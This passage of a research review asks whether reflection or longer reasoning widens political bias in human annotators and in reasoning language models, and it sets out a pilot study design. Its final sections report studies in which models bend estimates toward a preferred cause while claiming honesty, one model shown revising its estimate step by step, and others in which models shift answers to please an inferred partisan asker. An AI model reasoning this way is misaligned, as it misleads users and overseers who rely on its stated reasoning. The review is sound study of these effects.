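| | First study (150 students) | Second study, neutral pictures | Second study, unpleasant pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complicated string | 0.03 | 0.01 | 1.24 |
| Simple string (control) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
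| Stroop task | 1.01 | 0.84 | 1.41 |

In a neutral mood, memorising the complicated string removed the double standard, as in 2008, while the Stroop task increased it. After participants saw unpleasant pictures, memorising the complicated string increased it too. In a third study, students who had chosen to let a computer assign the tasks could misreport the result and take the easier one. Memorising the complicated string made misreporting less common in a neutral mood but made no difference in a bad mood.

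The researchers suggest that a memory task takes away the capacity to make excuses, while ego depletion takes away the self-control that restrains hypocrisy. If so, impairing deliberation does not always isolate intuition. The size of the effects is a reason for caution, because the double standard vanished almost entirely among students who memorised the complicated string, even though they rated its interference with their reading at only 2.9 out of 7, against 2.1 in the control group. If the reversal in a bad mood is real, it would matter for politics, because cases about abortion or police violence can upset people in a way that a story about a minor transgression usually doesn't.

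### Telling people to reflect

In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) tried to increase reflection, rather than reduce it as distraction experiments do, in participants who should have been good at it. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. They told half to consider arguments for and against their first reaction and to think about how they would respond to other versions of the case or other ways of describing it. This half had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case before answering.

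This group did take longer. The median time on the first case was 98 seconds, twice that of the control group.

Participants judged two trolley cases. In Switch, someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a track where it kills one. In the other case, someone stops the boxcar with a person's body, either pushing him in front of it (Push) or dropping him through a trapdoor (Drop). On a scale where 7 was extremely bad, Switch averaged 3.2 when it came first but 4.2 when it came second. People who had just condemned a push or a drop apparently felt they should be stricter about the switch. This resembles the consistency of Uhlmann's students, who also made their second verdict match their first.

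The instructions to reflect changed people's verdicts. Only 39% of the reflective group rated the two cases equally bad, compared with 54% of the control group, and the reflective group judged Push and Drop more harshly. But the order of the cases influenced the reflective group as much as the control group. Philosophers were equally susceptible, including ethics specialists and those who said they had settled opinions on the trolley problem.

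Reflection did not reduce the effect of wording either. One case described a disease expected to kill 800 people. A safe programme would save 200 for certain, and a risky one had a one in four chance of saving everybody. Among philosophers, 32% preferred the risky programme when the options were described by how many people would be saved, and 79% did when equivalent options were described by how many would die. Among comparison participants, the figures were 43% and 83%. The effect was no smaller among people asked to imagine other descriptions of the case.

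The experiment found no change in bias, even though the verdicts themselves shifted. It was large enough to have a good chance of detecting quite small differences. Its relevance here is limited because nobody has a stake in the order of two trolley cases, so a person told to reflect has no motive to defend this kind of bias and may not know it is there. People can notice political sympathy more easily, but they also have more reason to protect it.

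Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found a sign that verdicts can shape principles. They asked whether killing a person as a means of saving others is worse than killing them as a side effect, as the doctrine of double effect holds. Push and Drop both use the victim as a means, so which one people had seen should not affect their answer. Among non-philosophers, 60% of those who had seen Push endorsed the doctrine, compared with 50% of those who had seen Drop. The push had felt much worse than the switch, and people could use the doctrine as a respectable reason for the difference. The trend among philosophers was similar but not statistically significant.

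### Giving people reasons

In *Reasons probably won't change your mind*, Stanley, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) asked participants to choose between two options in a moral dilemma. They then gave participants reasons for the chosen option, the other option, or both, and asked them to choose again. Most participants kept their first decision whichever reasons they had read. They also thought the reasons on their own side were better.

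This resembles moral dumbfounding in that people keep their verdict despite the arguments, but here they still had plenty of reasons to give. It is weak evidence of amplification, because repeating a decision doesn't change the gap between two groups.

Rehren (2020) compared people's moral judgments at different times and found changes that could not easily be explained by people changing their minds in light of reasons. Some of the difference between a quick verdict and a considered one may therefore come from the ordinary instability of moral judgment. An experiment needs a group that answers twice without any instruction to reflect, so that researchers can subtract the change that occurs anyway.

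Asking people to come up with their own reasons can change their verdicts. Kara-Yakoubian (2025), in *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas*, describes three experiments by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. Each person judged 48 dilemmas that varied in the good and bad consequences of an act and in whether the act followed or broke a moral norm, such as "do not lie" or "help those in need". The researchers told some participants to think about the reasons for their answers and others to rely on their intuitions.

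In all three experiments, people who thought about reasons gave verdicts that followed moral norms more closely, but they paid more attention to consequences in only one. In the third experiment, people who thought about their intuitions showed no similar increase in following norms. Time spent on the dilemmas did not consistently explain the difference. What people think about evidently matters as well as how long they think, so it is risky to treat "reflection" as one thing.

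Reflection favoured norms here, which also fits poorly with Paxton, Ungar and Greene's finding that taking the CRT first made reflective people more utilitarian, and so more focused on outcomes. The experiments differ too much to compare directly, but neither shift is a reduction in bias.

Greater attention to norms could leave the partisan gap unchanged or widen it. Suppose an annotator rates her own side's road blockade 4 and the other side's 3. Thinking about reasons reminds her that people shouldn't trap strangers in their cars. If she applies this norm to both groups, the ratings might fall to 3 and 2, leaving the gap at one point. If she remembers it only when judging the other side, the ratings become 4 and 2, and the gap doubles. Uhlmann's experiments show that people can use principles selectively. Ng and colleagues did not vary the politics of the people in their dilemmas, so their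 experiments can't show which of these happens.

### Biases that people approve of

Whether reflection corrects a bias depends partly on whether the person wants it corrected. Kunda's theory assumes that people want to see themselves as objective and would be embarrassed to notice a bias. Cusimano and Lombrozo (2023), in *People recognize and condone their own morally motivated reasoning*, argue that moral biases are an exception. In their first two studies, they asked 122 and 225 Americans about propositions such as whether God exists or whether people have free will. When participants considered a belief morally good, they felt more justified in holding it than their own assessment of the evidence would explain.

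In three further studies, Cusimano and Lombrozo gave participants a moral motive to accept or reject a belief, for example by making it seem respectful or disrespectful to somebody. Participants noticed that moral considerations had influenced their reasoning but still rated it as ideal. People usually attribute more bias to others than to themselves, but participants in these studies did not.

Cusimano and Lombrozo studied beliefs about facts and explicitly not moral beliefs such as "murder is wrong", so applying their results to moral verdicts requires an inference. The inference is plausible, since people who let morality influence what they think is true are unlikely to be stricter about what they think is right. The stereotype experiments that Fine reviewed also support it, because participants held back only the stereotypes they disapproved of.

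Uhlmann's liberals would apparently want to be corrected. They said that race should not count, and they acted accordingly as soon as they saw both cases. An annotator who favours her party's protesters might do the same if someone pointed it out. Or she might reply that the other party threatens democracy and that its supporters deserve less benefit of the doubt. She would then not regard the gap between her ratings as a mistake, and a minute's reflection could lead her to widen it, because she would be applying her view more thoroughly than she did at first.

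The matched pair also does not work as a test for such a person, because it detects a broken standard only where people accept that the feature is irrelevant. Uhlmann and colleagues asked about race and nationality but not about party. A survey asking the annotators whether party should count would show how many see their leniency as an error. Annotators who see it that way have their own reason to correct it when they think again. Those who think party should count would need an argument against that principle, which an instruction to reflect does not provide.

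## When asking annotators to reflect would entrench political bias

Developers usually collect judgments of each example from several annotators, whom they can recruit through crowdwork platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. When annotators disagree, developers mostly take a majority vote, average the ratings or ask an expert to decide, as Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) describe in *Label from Somewhere*. Reflection entrenches political bias in the data if it widens the partisan gap between annotators and so moves the combined label further towards the majority's side.

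Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026), in *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, paid workers $15 an hour to label posts about the 2024 US election. Three workers judged each post, taking about 28 seconds each, so each judgment cost about 12 cents. Making them think for a full minute would have more than doubled that cost, so a developer needs some reason to expect better labels.

### Annotators' politics and their labels

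Annotators with different politics often label the same text differently, but the size and direction of the difference depend on what they are judging. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI answers to prompts about gender. Conservatives rated the answers 27.9% higher than liberals for sensitivity and 27% higher for emotional awareness. These percentages come from a model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the five-point scale. Politics did not predict ratings of toxicity, helpfulness or stereotyping.

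Ali and colleagues then trained language models on the ratings. Models trained on liberals' ratings did 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, so the annotators' politics affected the models' behavior.

In the election study, workers further to the right applied the label "hate speech" more often (a correlation of about 0.14). This seems to conflict with an older paper, *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2022), which found that more conservative annotators were less likely to call anti-Black language toxic, though more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. The two results may be compatible, because Wang's definition of hate speech included false statements that damage a person's reputation, so it covered attacks on politicians as well as on minorities.

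The election result is also fragile. Wang and colleagues had only 34 workers, of whom 14 were Democrats and three were Republicans, and their tests treated roughly 3,000 labels as if each came from a different person. The habits of one or two conservative workers could have produced the pattern.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, avoided this problem by accounting for each annotator's tendency to rate high or low. They analysed four collections of ratings of harmful language. In the two they analysed in full, with 1,385 and 262 annotators, no annotator trait, including politics, reliably predicted ratings by itself. In the larger one, politics mattered in combination with age. Older conservatives gave lower hate-speech ratings than younger ones, while older liberals gave higher ratings than younger ones. Their method pushes small and uncertain effects towards zero, so it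 could have missed a modest effect of politics. Still, the results suggest that an annotator's politics are a poor guide to how harshly they rate posts in general.

Politics has less influence on how annotators answer questions of fact. In *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026), Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about Covid vaccination. Their party affiliation was related to how they classified a comment's subject (p < 0.001), but not to whether they thought the writer had been vaccinated (p = 0.43) or regretted it (p = 0.21). Politics is also not always the trait that matters most. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) links polarised labels for toxicity and hate speech to several traits of annotators, most consistently their ethnicity.

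The partisan gap is easier to see when people judge AI answers about political disputes. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), GPT's default answers averaged an approval score of 0.72 from people on the liberal side of an issue and 0.60 from people on the conservative side. A developer who trained a model on approval from a mostly liberal pool would reward answers that conservatives like less.

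### What happens when annotators reflect

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned annotators to think for longer, or to follow an instruction to think carefully, and then measured political bias in their labels. The expectation that reflection would entrench bias is therefore inferred from laboratory experiments whose participants were not labelling data for an AI system. A few studies of annotators come close enough to the missing experiment to be informative.

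In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) had people think about their own lives before labelling ambiguous posts about immigration, religion or gender. Sixty annotators read a short story about a local dispute, answered roughly five questions from a language model on how the topic related to their experience, and received a first-person summary of their answers. They then rated ten posts for harmfulness on a five-point scale. A control group of 44 rated the same posts without these steps.

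The annotators who had talked about their experience gave higher harm ratings (3.12 versus 2.78 on average) and disagreed with one another more. On posts about gender, the two groups had almost the same average (2.88 versus 2.94), but the ratings were more spread out. Munir and colleagues infer that annotators had moved in opposite directions and the changes cancelled out in the average. A developer who kept only average labels would miss such polarization.

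However, few people judged each topic, and the gender group had only 24 annotators. Munir and colleagues recruited annotators based on experiences and identities, such as migration or religion, and did not compare political sides. Talking to a language model about one's life also differs from thinking privately about a case. Both groups had to write at least 50 words to justify each rating, so the control group was reflecting too.

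The written reasons are perhaps more informative than the ratings. In a sample from 24 annotators, 51% of the reasons given after the conversation were based on the annotator's own experience, group or familiarity with how such things are said, compared with 21% in the control group. Reasons based only on the wording of the post fell from 41% to 13%. Yet annotators settled on a single reading about as often as before. Asking annotators to think about who they are may therefore make them rely less on the text without making them less sure of their verdicts.

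Evidence on reflective ability is mixed. In *K-HATERS*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2023) gave a Korean version of the Cognitive Reflection Test to people who had labelled news comments for hate speech. They trained one model on labels from annotators who scored zero and another on an equal number of labels from the other annotators. The first model was less accurate, and its error rates varied more between the groups the comments attacked. But the labels used to measure accuracy came from the whole pool, so part of the lower accuracy may only mean that low scorers disagreed with the majority. In *The COVID-19 Infodemic* (2020), workers judged whether statements about the pandemic were true, and their test scores were unrelated to the quality of their judgments. Neither study measured whether high scorers favoured their own political side.

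### Conditions for entrenchment

The laboratory findings suggest that asking annotators to reflect is most likely to entrench bias when four things are true at once: the verdict signals loyalty to a group, nothing in the task rewards or checks accuracy, annotators look for reasons on only one side, and the annotator pool leans toward one political side.

Few moral verdicts signal political loyalty. Whether a customer was rude to a waiter, for example, has no obvious political side, so an annotator who reflects on it has no party to defend. But whether protesters may block a road becomes a political question if she knows their cause. If she supports it, she may feel uncomfortable condemning them, even anonymously, and use the extra minute to look for excuses.

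Laboratory work on climate arguments suggests that thinking can also widen the gap by making factual beliefs more influential. The combined label would then move in the same way, but annotators would need better information rather than a reminder to be impartial.

Most annotators' pay depends little on accuracy. A person who thinks hard about a moral case earns the same as one who guesses, and there is no answer key to show which did better. According to the goal-by-effort proposal, without a reward for accuracy, extra effort serves whichever goal the annotator already had. Many projects check whether an annotator agrees with the others, but in a pool that leans left this mostly rewards left-leaning verdicts, and conservatives who want to keep the work might learn to give them.

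Some developers judge annotators' answers against their own preferences. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's researchers did this for InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to turn away annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Annotators hired this way have a definite standard to apply, and reflection may help them apply it. If that standard has a political lean, the lean comes from the researchers, and careful annotators will reproduce it more faithfully than careless ones.

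Haidt's comparison of moral reasoning to a lawyer's suggests that people will look for reasons on only one side, and an "explain your answer" box may encourage this. The annotator has already chosen her verdict when she reaches the box, so she only has to give reasons that support it. Reading these explanations may not reveal bias to a developer, because people can write convincing reasons for a verdict they never gave.

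In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 annotators to pick the better of two AI answers and then justify their choice. Four times for each annotator, the page secretly showed the rejected answer as the one they had chosen. The annotators failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One had preferred an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, praised it as specific and accurate.

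These annotators had little at stake in a question about Lucifer. In earlier experiments that Wu cites, people noticed between a third and a half of such swaps when the subject was their own moral or political attitudes. An annotator would probably notice if a page reversed her verdict on a protest she cared about. Still, a fluent explanation is weak evidence that she weighed both sides, or even that the reasons she gives influenced her decision.

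If reflection moves two equally large groups of annotators with opposing politics apart by the same amount, the average used as the final label doesn't change. If one group is larger, the average moves towards that group's view.

### When reflection should help

Reflection can correct a judgment when an annotator has missed part of the text. In the study by Arzberger and colleagues, 30 crowd workers rated the fairness of a job advertisement and a skincare advertisement, then went back and marked the passages that had influenced them. One had called the job "very fair". On rereading the advertisement, she noticed that it required native English speakers, which could exclude fluent bilingual people. The study had no control group, so we don't know how many people would have noticed such things on an ordinary second reading. But the task did lead her to reread the text, and people of any party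 could check that the requirement was there.

Some moral cases also depend on a calculation. A text might defend a company's redundancies as even-handed because the company dismissed 60 men and only 30 women. But if it had employed 300 men and 100 women, it dismissed 20% of the men and 30% of the women. An annotator who stops at the first comparison may call the decision fair to women for a bad reason. Thinking longer could help her find the right comparison, though the experiments on prayer rooms suggest that printing the percentages would be more reliable.

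A written rule can do for a moral label what the percentages do here. Suppose the developer tells annotators to mark a post as harmful if it threatens violence against anyone, whatever that person has done. The annotator then only has to decide whether the post contains a threat, not how much sympathy the target deserves, and a second person can check her answer against the rule. Reflection should then make her labels more accurate, at least if she applies the rule to both sides. Asking her to quote the threatening words would make it harder for her to find threats only in her opponents' posts.

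A rule moves the moral decision from the annotators to the person who wrote the rule. A developer who wants to know what the public thinks of a protest can't use one, because a rule that settled the question would replace the opinions the developer wants to collect.

### How a leaning pool moves the average

An invented example shows how much the annotator pool can matter. Annotators rate how acceptable a protest is, from 1 to 7. Group A, which sympathises with the cause, gives the protest an average rating of 5, while group B, which opposes the cause, gives it an average of 3. After reflection, group A's average rises to 5.5 and group B's falls to 2.5.

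| | Group A | Group B | Gap | Average if 70% are in A | Average if half are in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reflection | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| After reflection | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 4.0 |

In the leaning pool, reflection raises the label from 4.4 to 4.6. Adding more annotators from the same pool would not remove this shift, because they would lean the same way. In the evenly split pool, the label stays at 4.0 even though the two groups have moved further apart. The even split is only a benchmark for measuring the effect of the lean, and the morally correct rating for the protest might be a 2 or a 6.

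The annotators' political lean matters more here than reflection. It put the quick label 0.4 points above the benchmark, and reflection added another 0.2. A developer worried about political bias might therefore do more good by changing who judges the cases than by changing how long they think.

The general rule is short. Let p be the share of annotators in group A, and suppose that reflection raises group A's average by a and lowers group B's by b. Then

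change in the label = pa − (1 − p)b

With p = 0.7 and both groups moving by half a point, the label rises by 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.2. An evenly split pool cancels the effect of reflection only when the two groups move by equal amounts. If only group A moves, perhaps because only its members feel that their loyalty is at stake, the label in that pool rises by 0.25.

A majority vote can exaggerate the annotator pool's political lean. If 70% of a large pool is in group A and a developer picks three annotators at random for each case, group A will have the majority in about 78% of cases.

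A developer who can't recruit evenly could instead give each group's average equal weight, but this requires a record of the annotators' politics, which many projects don't have. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), six people in Germany labelled TikTok comments as anti-immigrant or not. The researchers acknowledge as a limitation that they didn't screen the annotators for political orientation.

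### Less noise can look like more bias

Reflection may also make labels look more partisan without changing anybody's view. Quick ratings contain random errors, since people misread a word, press the wrong number or feel more generous in the morning. In a second invented example, group A again averages 5 and group B averages 3, and random variation gives each group's ratings a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Reflection removes some of the errors, so the standard deviation falls to 1.0 while both averages stay the same.

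Researchers often report a standardised gap, which is the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them. Here it rises from 2/1.5 = 1.33 to 2/1.0 = 2.0. In an evenly split pool, the share of variation in ratings explained by group membership rises from 31% to 50%. Anyone relying on either figure would conclude that reflection had made annotators much more partisan, although the raw gap is still two points and no one's views have changed.

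The outcome is different if the developer records only "acceptable" or "not acceptable". Suppose that an annotator calls the protest acceptable when her rating would be above 4, and that ratings follow a bell curve. Before reflection, 75% of group A and 25% of group B say "acceptable". After reflection, 84% and 16% do, because random error puts fewer people on the wrong side of 4. The gap between the groups grows from 50 to 68 percentage points. In a pool that is 70% group A, the share of "acceptable" labels also rises, from 60% to 64%. The training data have become more lopsided, even though reflection has only helped people report the views they already held.

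This kind of noise can change many real labels. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed highly inconsistent annotators from existing data, and the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. Average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. The inconsistency pushed ratings in a particular direction, so it was not purely random. If reflection makes people more consistent, then, average ratings may shift for reasons unrelated to party loyalty.

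### A pilot for one project

A developer can first run a small pilot to test whether asking annotators to reflect would entrench bias in a particular project. The pilot would use matched pairs of cases that differ only in the political group involved.

1. The developer writes 20 matched pairs that resemble the project's real cases.
2. Democrats and Republicans from the project's usual pool take part. The developer gets their party from the platform's records or asks for it after the task, since asking beforehand could remind them of their loyalties. Munir and colleagues left such questions until after the labelling in their control group for a similar reason.
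3. Each annotator rates one version of every case on a 7-point scale. Ten cases, chosen at random, involve her own side and ten involve the other side. Nobody sees both versions of a case, because people who notice the pair tend to make their ratings match.
4. A random half of the annotators get the instruction to reflect, in the words the project would use. The others get the ordinary instructions. Everyone gives a single answer to each case, so that nobody has a quick first verdict to defend.
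5. For each annotator, the developer subtracts her average rating of the other side's cases from her average rating of her own side's. This is her own-side difference. The result of the pilot is how much the average own-side difference changes with the instruction.

If the average own-side difference is 0.8 points under ordinary instructions and 1.1 points among annotators told to reflect, the instruction has widened the difference by 0.3 points. The calculation uses points on the original scale because a standardised difference, or a difference in yes-or-no labels, could grow just because the ratings became less noisy.

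The pilot needs a fairly large number of people. Own-side differences vary from one annotator to another, and a change of 0.2 standard deviations is small enough to be easily missed. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, with the usual two-sided 5% test, the number of annotators needed in each arm is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.2² ≈ 390

That makes about 780 annotators in all. Detecting a change half as large would take four times as many. Independents don't count towards the total because they have no side of their own. Only half the workers in Wang's election study were Democrats or Republicans, so the developer may have to recruit well beyond the usual pool.

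The pilot can detect smaller changes with the same number of annotators if each one rates more cases. If annotators' true own-side differences have a standard deviation of 0.8 points and each rating carries random error of 1.5 points, ten cases on each side would let the pilot reliably detect a change of about 0.2 points. With only one case on each side, random error would account for most of the variation, and the pilot could reliably detect only changes of about 0.45 points or more.

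The cost is modest. At $15 an hour, paying 390 people to work through 20 cases each would cost about $900 at 28 seconds per case, or about $1,950 at a minute per case. Platform fees and a short questionnaire would add to this.

Extra measurements would make the result easier to interpret. The developer could ask what each annotator thinks of the issues in the cases, since party is only a rough guide to opinion. Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, in *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, measured bias this way by comparing workers' opinions on particular topics with their labels on those topics. The developer could also record the time spent on each case and ask a few factual questions about the texts, such as how long the road was blocked. If people told to reflect take no longer and remember no more than the others, the instruction has probably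 failed to make them reflect, but the pilot would still have shown the developer whether to use it.

### What each result would justify

If the own-side difference clearly grows, the developer should leave the instruction out for cases of this kind. Asking annotators how they would judge the same act by the other side might work better, but that would need its own test. The growth would not show that the quick labels are morally right. The developer can also measure how far each group's ratings moved in the pilot and use the equation for the leaning pool to estimate how much the final labels would shift.

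If the difference clearly shrinks, the instruction is worth using, provided the ratings still separate a peaceful march from an arson attack as sharply as before. Annotators who feel unsure may give everything a 4, the middle of the scale, which would shrink the difference but make the labels useless.

A result near zero is informative if the estimate is precise. With 390 people in each arm, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.14 standard deviations either side of the estimate. An estimate of zero would therefore rule out a change of 0.2 in either direction, and the developer could decide on other grounds. An estimate of 0.1 would be inconclusive, since the interval would run from slightly below zero to 0.24.

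Another reason to ask annotators to reflect is reliability. If reflection cuts random error from 1.5 points to 1.0, as in the second example, the average of four reflective annotators is as precise as the average of nine quick ones. Even if reflection doubled the time each judgment took, the four would take less time in total than the nine. But greater precision doesn't correct the political lean of the pool, which is the same whether the developer recruits four annotators from it or nine.

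The pilot's result would apply only to the instruction, annotator pool and kind of case tested. Maurer and colleagues found that the effects of annotators' traits varied considerably between sets of texts, even when all the texts concerned harmful language. A developer who switches from protests to jokes, or replaces the human annotators with language models, would have to run the pilot again.

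## Whether language models that reason first show the same bias

Language models now produce many of the labels that developers once paid people for. Many of these models write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and developers can often switch it off or ask for more. If that reasoning amplified political bias, the damage could be greater than with human annotators, because one model may label every example. In the equation for a leaning pool, a single model is like a pool made up entirely of group A (p = 1), with no group B to offset its lean.

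### A model's lean and a persona's bias

Reasoning could change a model's default lean, which is the side it favours when there is nothing about politics in the prompt. It could also change a persona's bias, which is the favouritism that appears when the model is prompted to answer as, say, a conservative.

Suppose a model rates matched protests on the seven-point scale, once as a left-wing persona and once as a right-wing one. The table uses invented numbers to show how much higher each persona rates a protest by the left than an identical protest by the right. The average of the two figures is the lean the personas share, and half the difference between them is the bias due to the persona.

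| | Left-wing persona | Right-wing persona | Shared lean | Persona's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | +1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Reasoning shifts the lean | +1.9 | −0.1 | +0.9 | 1.0 |
| Reasoning amplifies the persona's bias | +2.1 | −1.1 | +0.5 | 1.6 |

A developer who doesn't use a persona needs to worry only about the model's own political lean. The bias that comes from a persona resembles the partisan gap between human annotators more closely than that lean does.

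Language models have default political leanings, and these can change when a model is given a persona. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, gave eight models the Political Compass Test, whose 62 propositions place a respondent on an economic and a social axis, each running from −10 to +10. Without a persona, the larger models scored as left-wing and libertarian. One mid-sized model scored −2.73 on the economic axis by default, +6.94 when given the persona of a laissez-faire supporter and −7.42 when given that of a Marxist.

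A language model's apparent political lean also depends on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), answers changed little when the asker claimed to be an ordinary American, a student or a retiree, but a partisan cue moved them about 13 times as far as the largest of those shifts.

Personas affect moral judgments too. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), political ideology and personality influenced verdicts about moral dilemmas more strongly and consistently than any other persona traits. In *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025) had models adopt politically extreme personas and label harmful content. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the personas tended to defend their own side on a politically targeted task. In larger models, personas agreed more with others of the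 same ideology and less with opponents.

That last result may reflect the ability claim, that better reasoners are more partisan, or larger models may simply be better at following the instruction to play a partisan. The persona can also have little effect on labels. When Debevc and colleagues studied hate speech, the choice of persona accounted for a standard deviation of at most 0.13 in the probability, from 0 to 1, that a model gave to "hate".

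### Human experiments rerun on models

Saloni Dash and colleagues reported in 2025 that models with assigned personas show human-like motivated reasoning. Pate, He and colleagues (2026) asked in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* whether models without personas do too. They repeated four experiments, originally run on 8,558 people, with ten models.

The original experiments tried to give people accuracy or directional goals. In one, people read about a US energy law and learned which party supported it. Those who expected to justify their party affiliation moved towards their party's position, while those who expected to justify their opinion did not. In another, on oil drilling and immigration, people followed their party only when the text described the parties as polarized.

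The models mostly failed to reproduce these patterns. Pate and colleagues compared average opinions across the conditions of each experiment using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. The best match was 0.53, for GPT-4o mini on the energy law, but the same model scored −0.26 on drilling and immigration. The models' judgments of arguments were somewhat closer to people's on drilling and immigration, where most correlations were between 0.38 and 0.52, but not on taxes and education.

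This doesn't show that the models were unbiased. A model without a persona has no party, so telling it to justify its party affiliation may have no effect. In the experiment on fracking and carbon nanotubes, the models supported the technologies in almost every condition, so there was little variation to compare. Pate and colleagues repeated that experiment with personas that included party affiliation, but correlations with human opinion stayed below 0.24.

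They also asked five models that do not normally reason first to give their reasoning before answering. This made the models no more like people, but it made most more consistent. For GPT-4o mini, the correlation between support for a policy and ratings of the arguments rose from 0.53 to 0.79 in one experiment and from 0.39 to 0.65 in another. The model may have based its opinions more on the arguments. But the question about support came first, so it may instead have fitted its ratings to its opinions, as Haidt would expect of a person.

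Missing answers were another problem. Four of the five reasoning models answered too rarely for a full analysis in at least two experiments. Whether a model answered also sometimes depended on the prompt. In the energy experiment, Claude 3 Haiku failed to answer mainly when the prompt encouraged a directional goal. If a model declines to judge one side's protests more often than the other's, the data can be skewed even if each remaining label is fair.

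### A chain of thought steered by identity

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, suggest why more reasoning might bring more bias. Their theory models people as if each had a language model in the brain. A person decides by completing a pattern, in effect predicting what someone like her does in a situation like this. The theory treats a quick judgment as a short chain of thought and reflection as a long one.

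Each step in the chain depends on what came before. The theory holds that people absorb some norms so thoroughly through repetition that the norms guide them without coming to mind as rules. When a norm of this kind belongs to a political identity, it can steer the whole chain. Leibo and colleagues illustrate this with a supporter of gun control who reads a table like Kahan's:

1. She recalls that her political identity is tied to the belief that gun control works.
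2. She sees that crime fell in more of the cities with a ban than it rose in, which suits her.
3. She works out the proportions and finds that crime fell in a larger share of the cities without a ban.
4. She suspects that she has made a mistake.
5. She objects that the two groups of cities probably differed to begin with, and goes back to the raw number of cities that improved.
6. She concludes that the ban reduced crime.

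The objection in step 5 is sensible, since nobody assigned the bans at random, but it applies equally to the raw numbers she prefers.

She would be wrong if she stopped at step 2, right at step 3, and wrong again by step 6, so her bias does not grow at every step. The amplification appears only when we compare this table with the version that has its column headings swapped. In that version, the quick answer is that the ban increased crime, but the calculation gives her the welcome answer that it reduced crime, so she has no reason to explain it away. She gets both tables wrong with a short chain of reasoning and only the congenial one right with a long chain, so the longer reasoning produces a gap in accuracy between them.

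Kahan and colleagues predict the same answers, but their explanation is that she stops at step 2 and never calculates. Requiring the calculation would therefore help under their explanation but not under Leibo's, in which she already calculates and then rejects the result.

Leibo and colleagues wrote the example to illustrate their theory and did not test it in an experiment. They rely on the motivated numeracy effect, which most later experiments failed to reproduce. Their theory also allows long chains of reasoning to correct mistakes, as in the bat-and-ball problem, so it is testable only if it specifies in advance when an identity will control the reasoning.

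### What longer reasoning does

Debevc and colleagues came close to testing the effect of reasoning on political bias. They ran four Qwen3 models with and without reasoning, using the same personas and matched prompts. Reasoning moved the economic scores 0.33 points to the left on average (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.56). The average change on the social axis was not distinguishable from zero.

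This looks more like a change in the shared lean than in the persona's bias, although an average shift can't show whether opposing personas also moved apart. The two modes also used different settings for randomness and length, so the reasoning may not have caused the shift.

Reasoning also made the scores less sensitive to the wording of the prompt. On the social axis, the standard deviation across wordings typically fell to 56% of its value without reasoning. Less variation widens standardised gaps, as it does with less noisy annotators, so the gap between two personas would grow by a factor of about 1.8 (1/0.56) even if their average scores stayed the same.

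In *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning*, Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues (2026) told three models to reason in character before labelling posts for hate speech. Personas that differed in politics agreed least in two of the models and tied for least in the third. Removing the instruction to reason made performance worse, especially at picking out the words that justified a label, but this result too leaves open whether reasoning brought left-wing and right-wing personas closer together.

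The most detailed evidence of a preference steering a model's reasoning comes from numerical estimates rather than party politics. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models without personas to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt said that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The models gave estimates on the "good" side too often. On a scale where 0 means no bias and 1 means every answer is on that side, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8 and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

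In one case, an estimate below 40 million would help the good cause. Claude Opus 4.6 revised its estimate from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly writing that it was giving an honest answer. A developer who checks a model's reasoning for bias could be misled in the same way as one who reads an annotator's explanation.

Yet in most of the models, longer reasoning was associated with less bias. Betley and colleagues suggest that this may be a selection effect, because models tend to reason for longer when their first estimate is on the "bad" side. Suppose a model makes 100 first estimates, 50 on the good side and 50 on the bad side. It stops at the good ones but keeps revising the bad ones, moving 25 of them to the good side. All the short chains of reasoning then end on the good side, but only half of the long ones do. The long chains therefore look unbiased,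 even though the first estimates were evenly split and revision produced all the bias.

This is selective effort of the kind Kahan and colleagues proposed. It also makes correlations between length and bias weak evidence about what reasoning does. *BiasTrace* (2026) reports the opposite correlation, with longer chains more likely to end in biased answers, but difficult questions could produce both.

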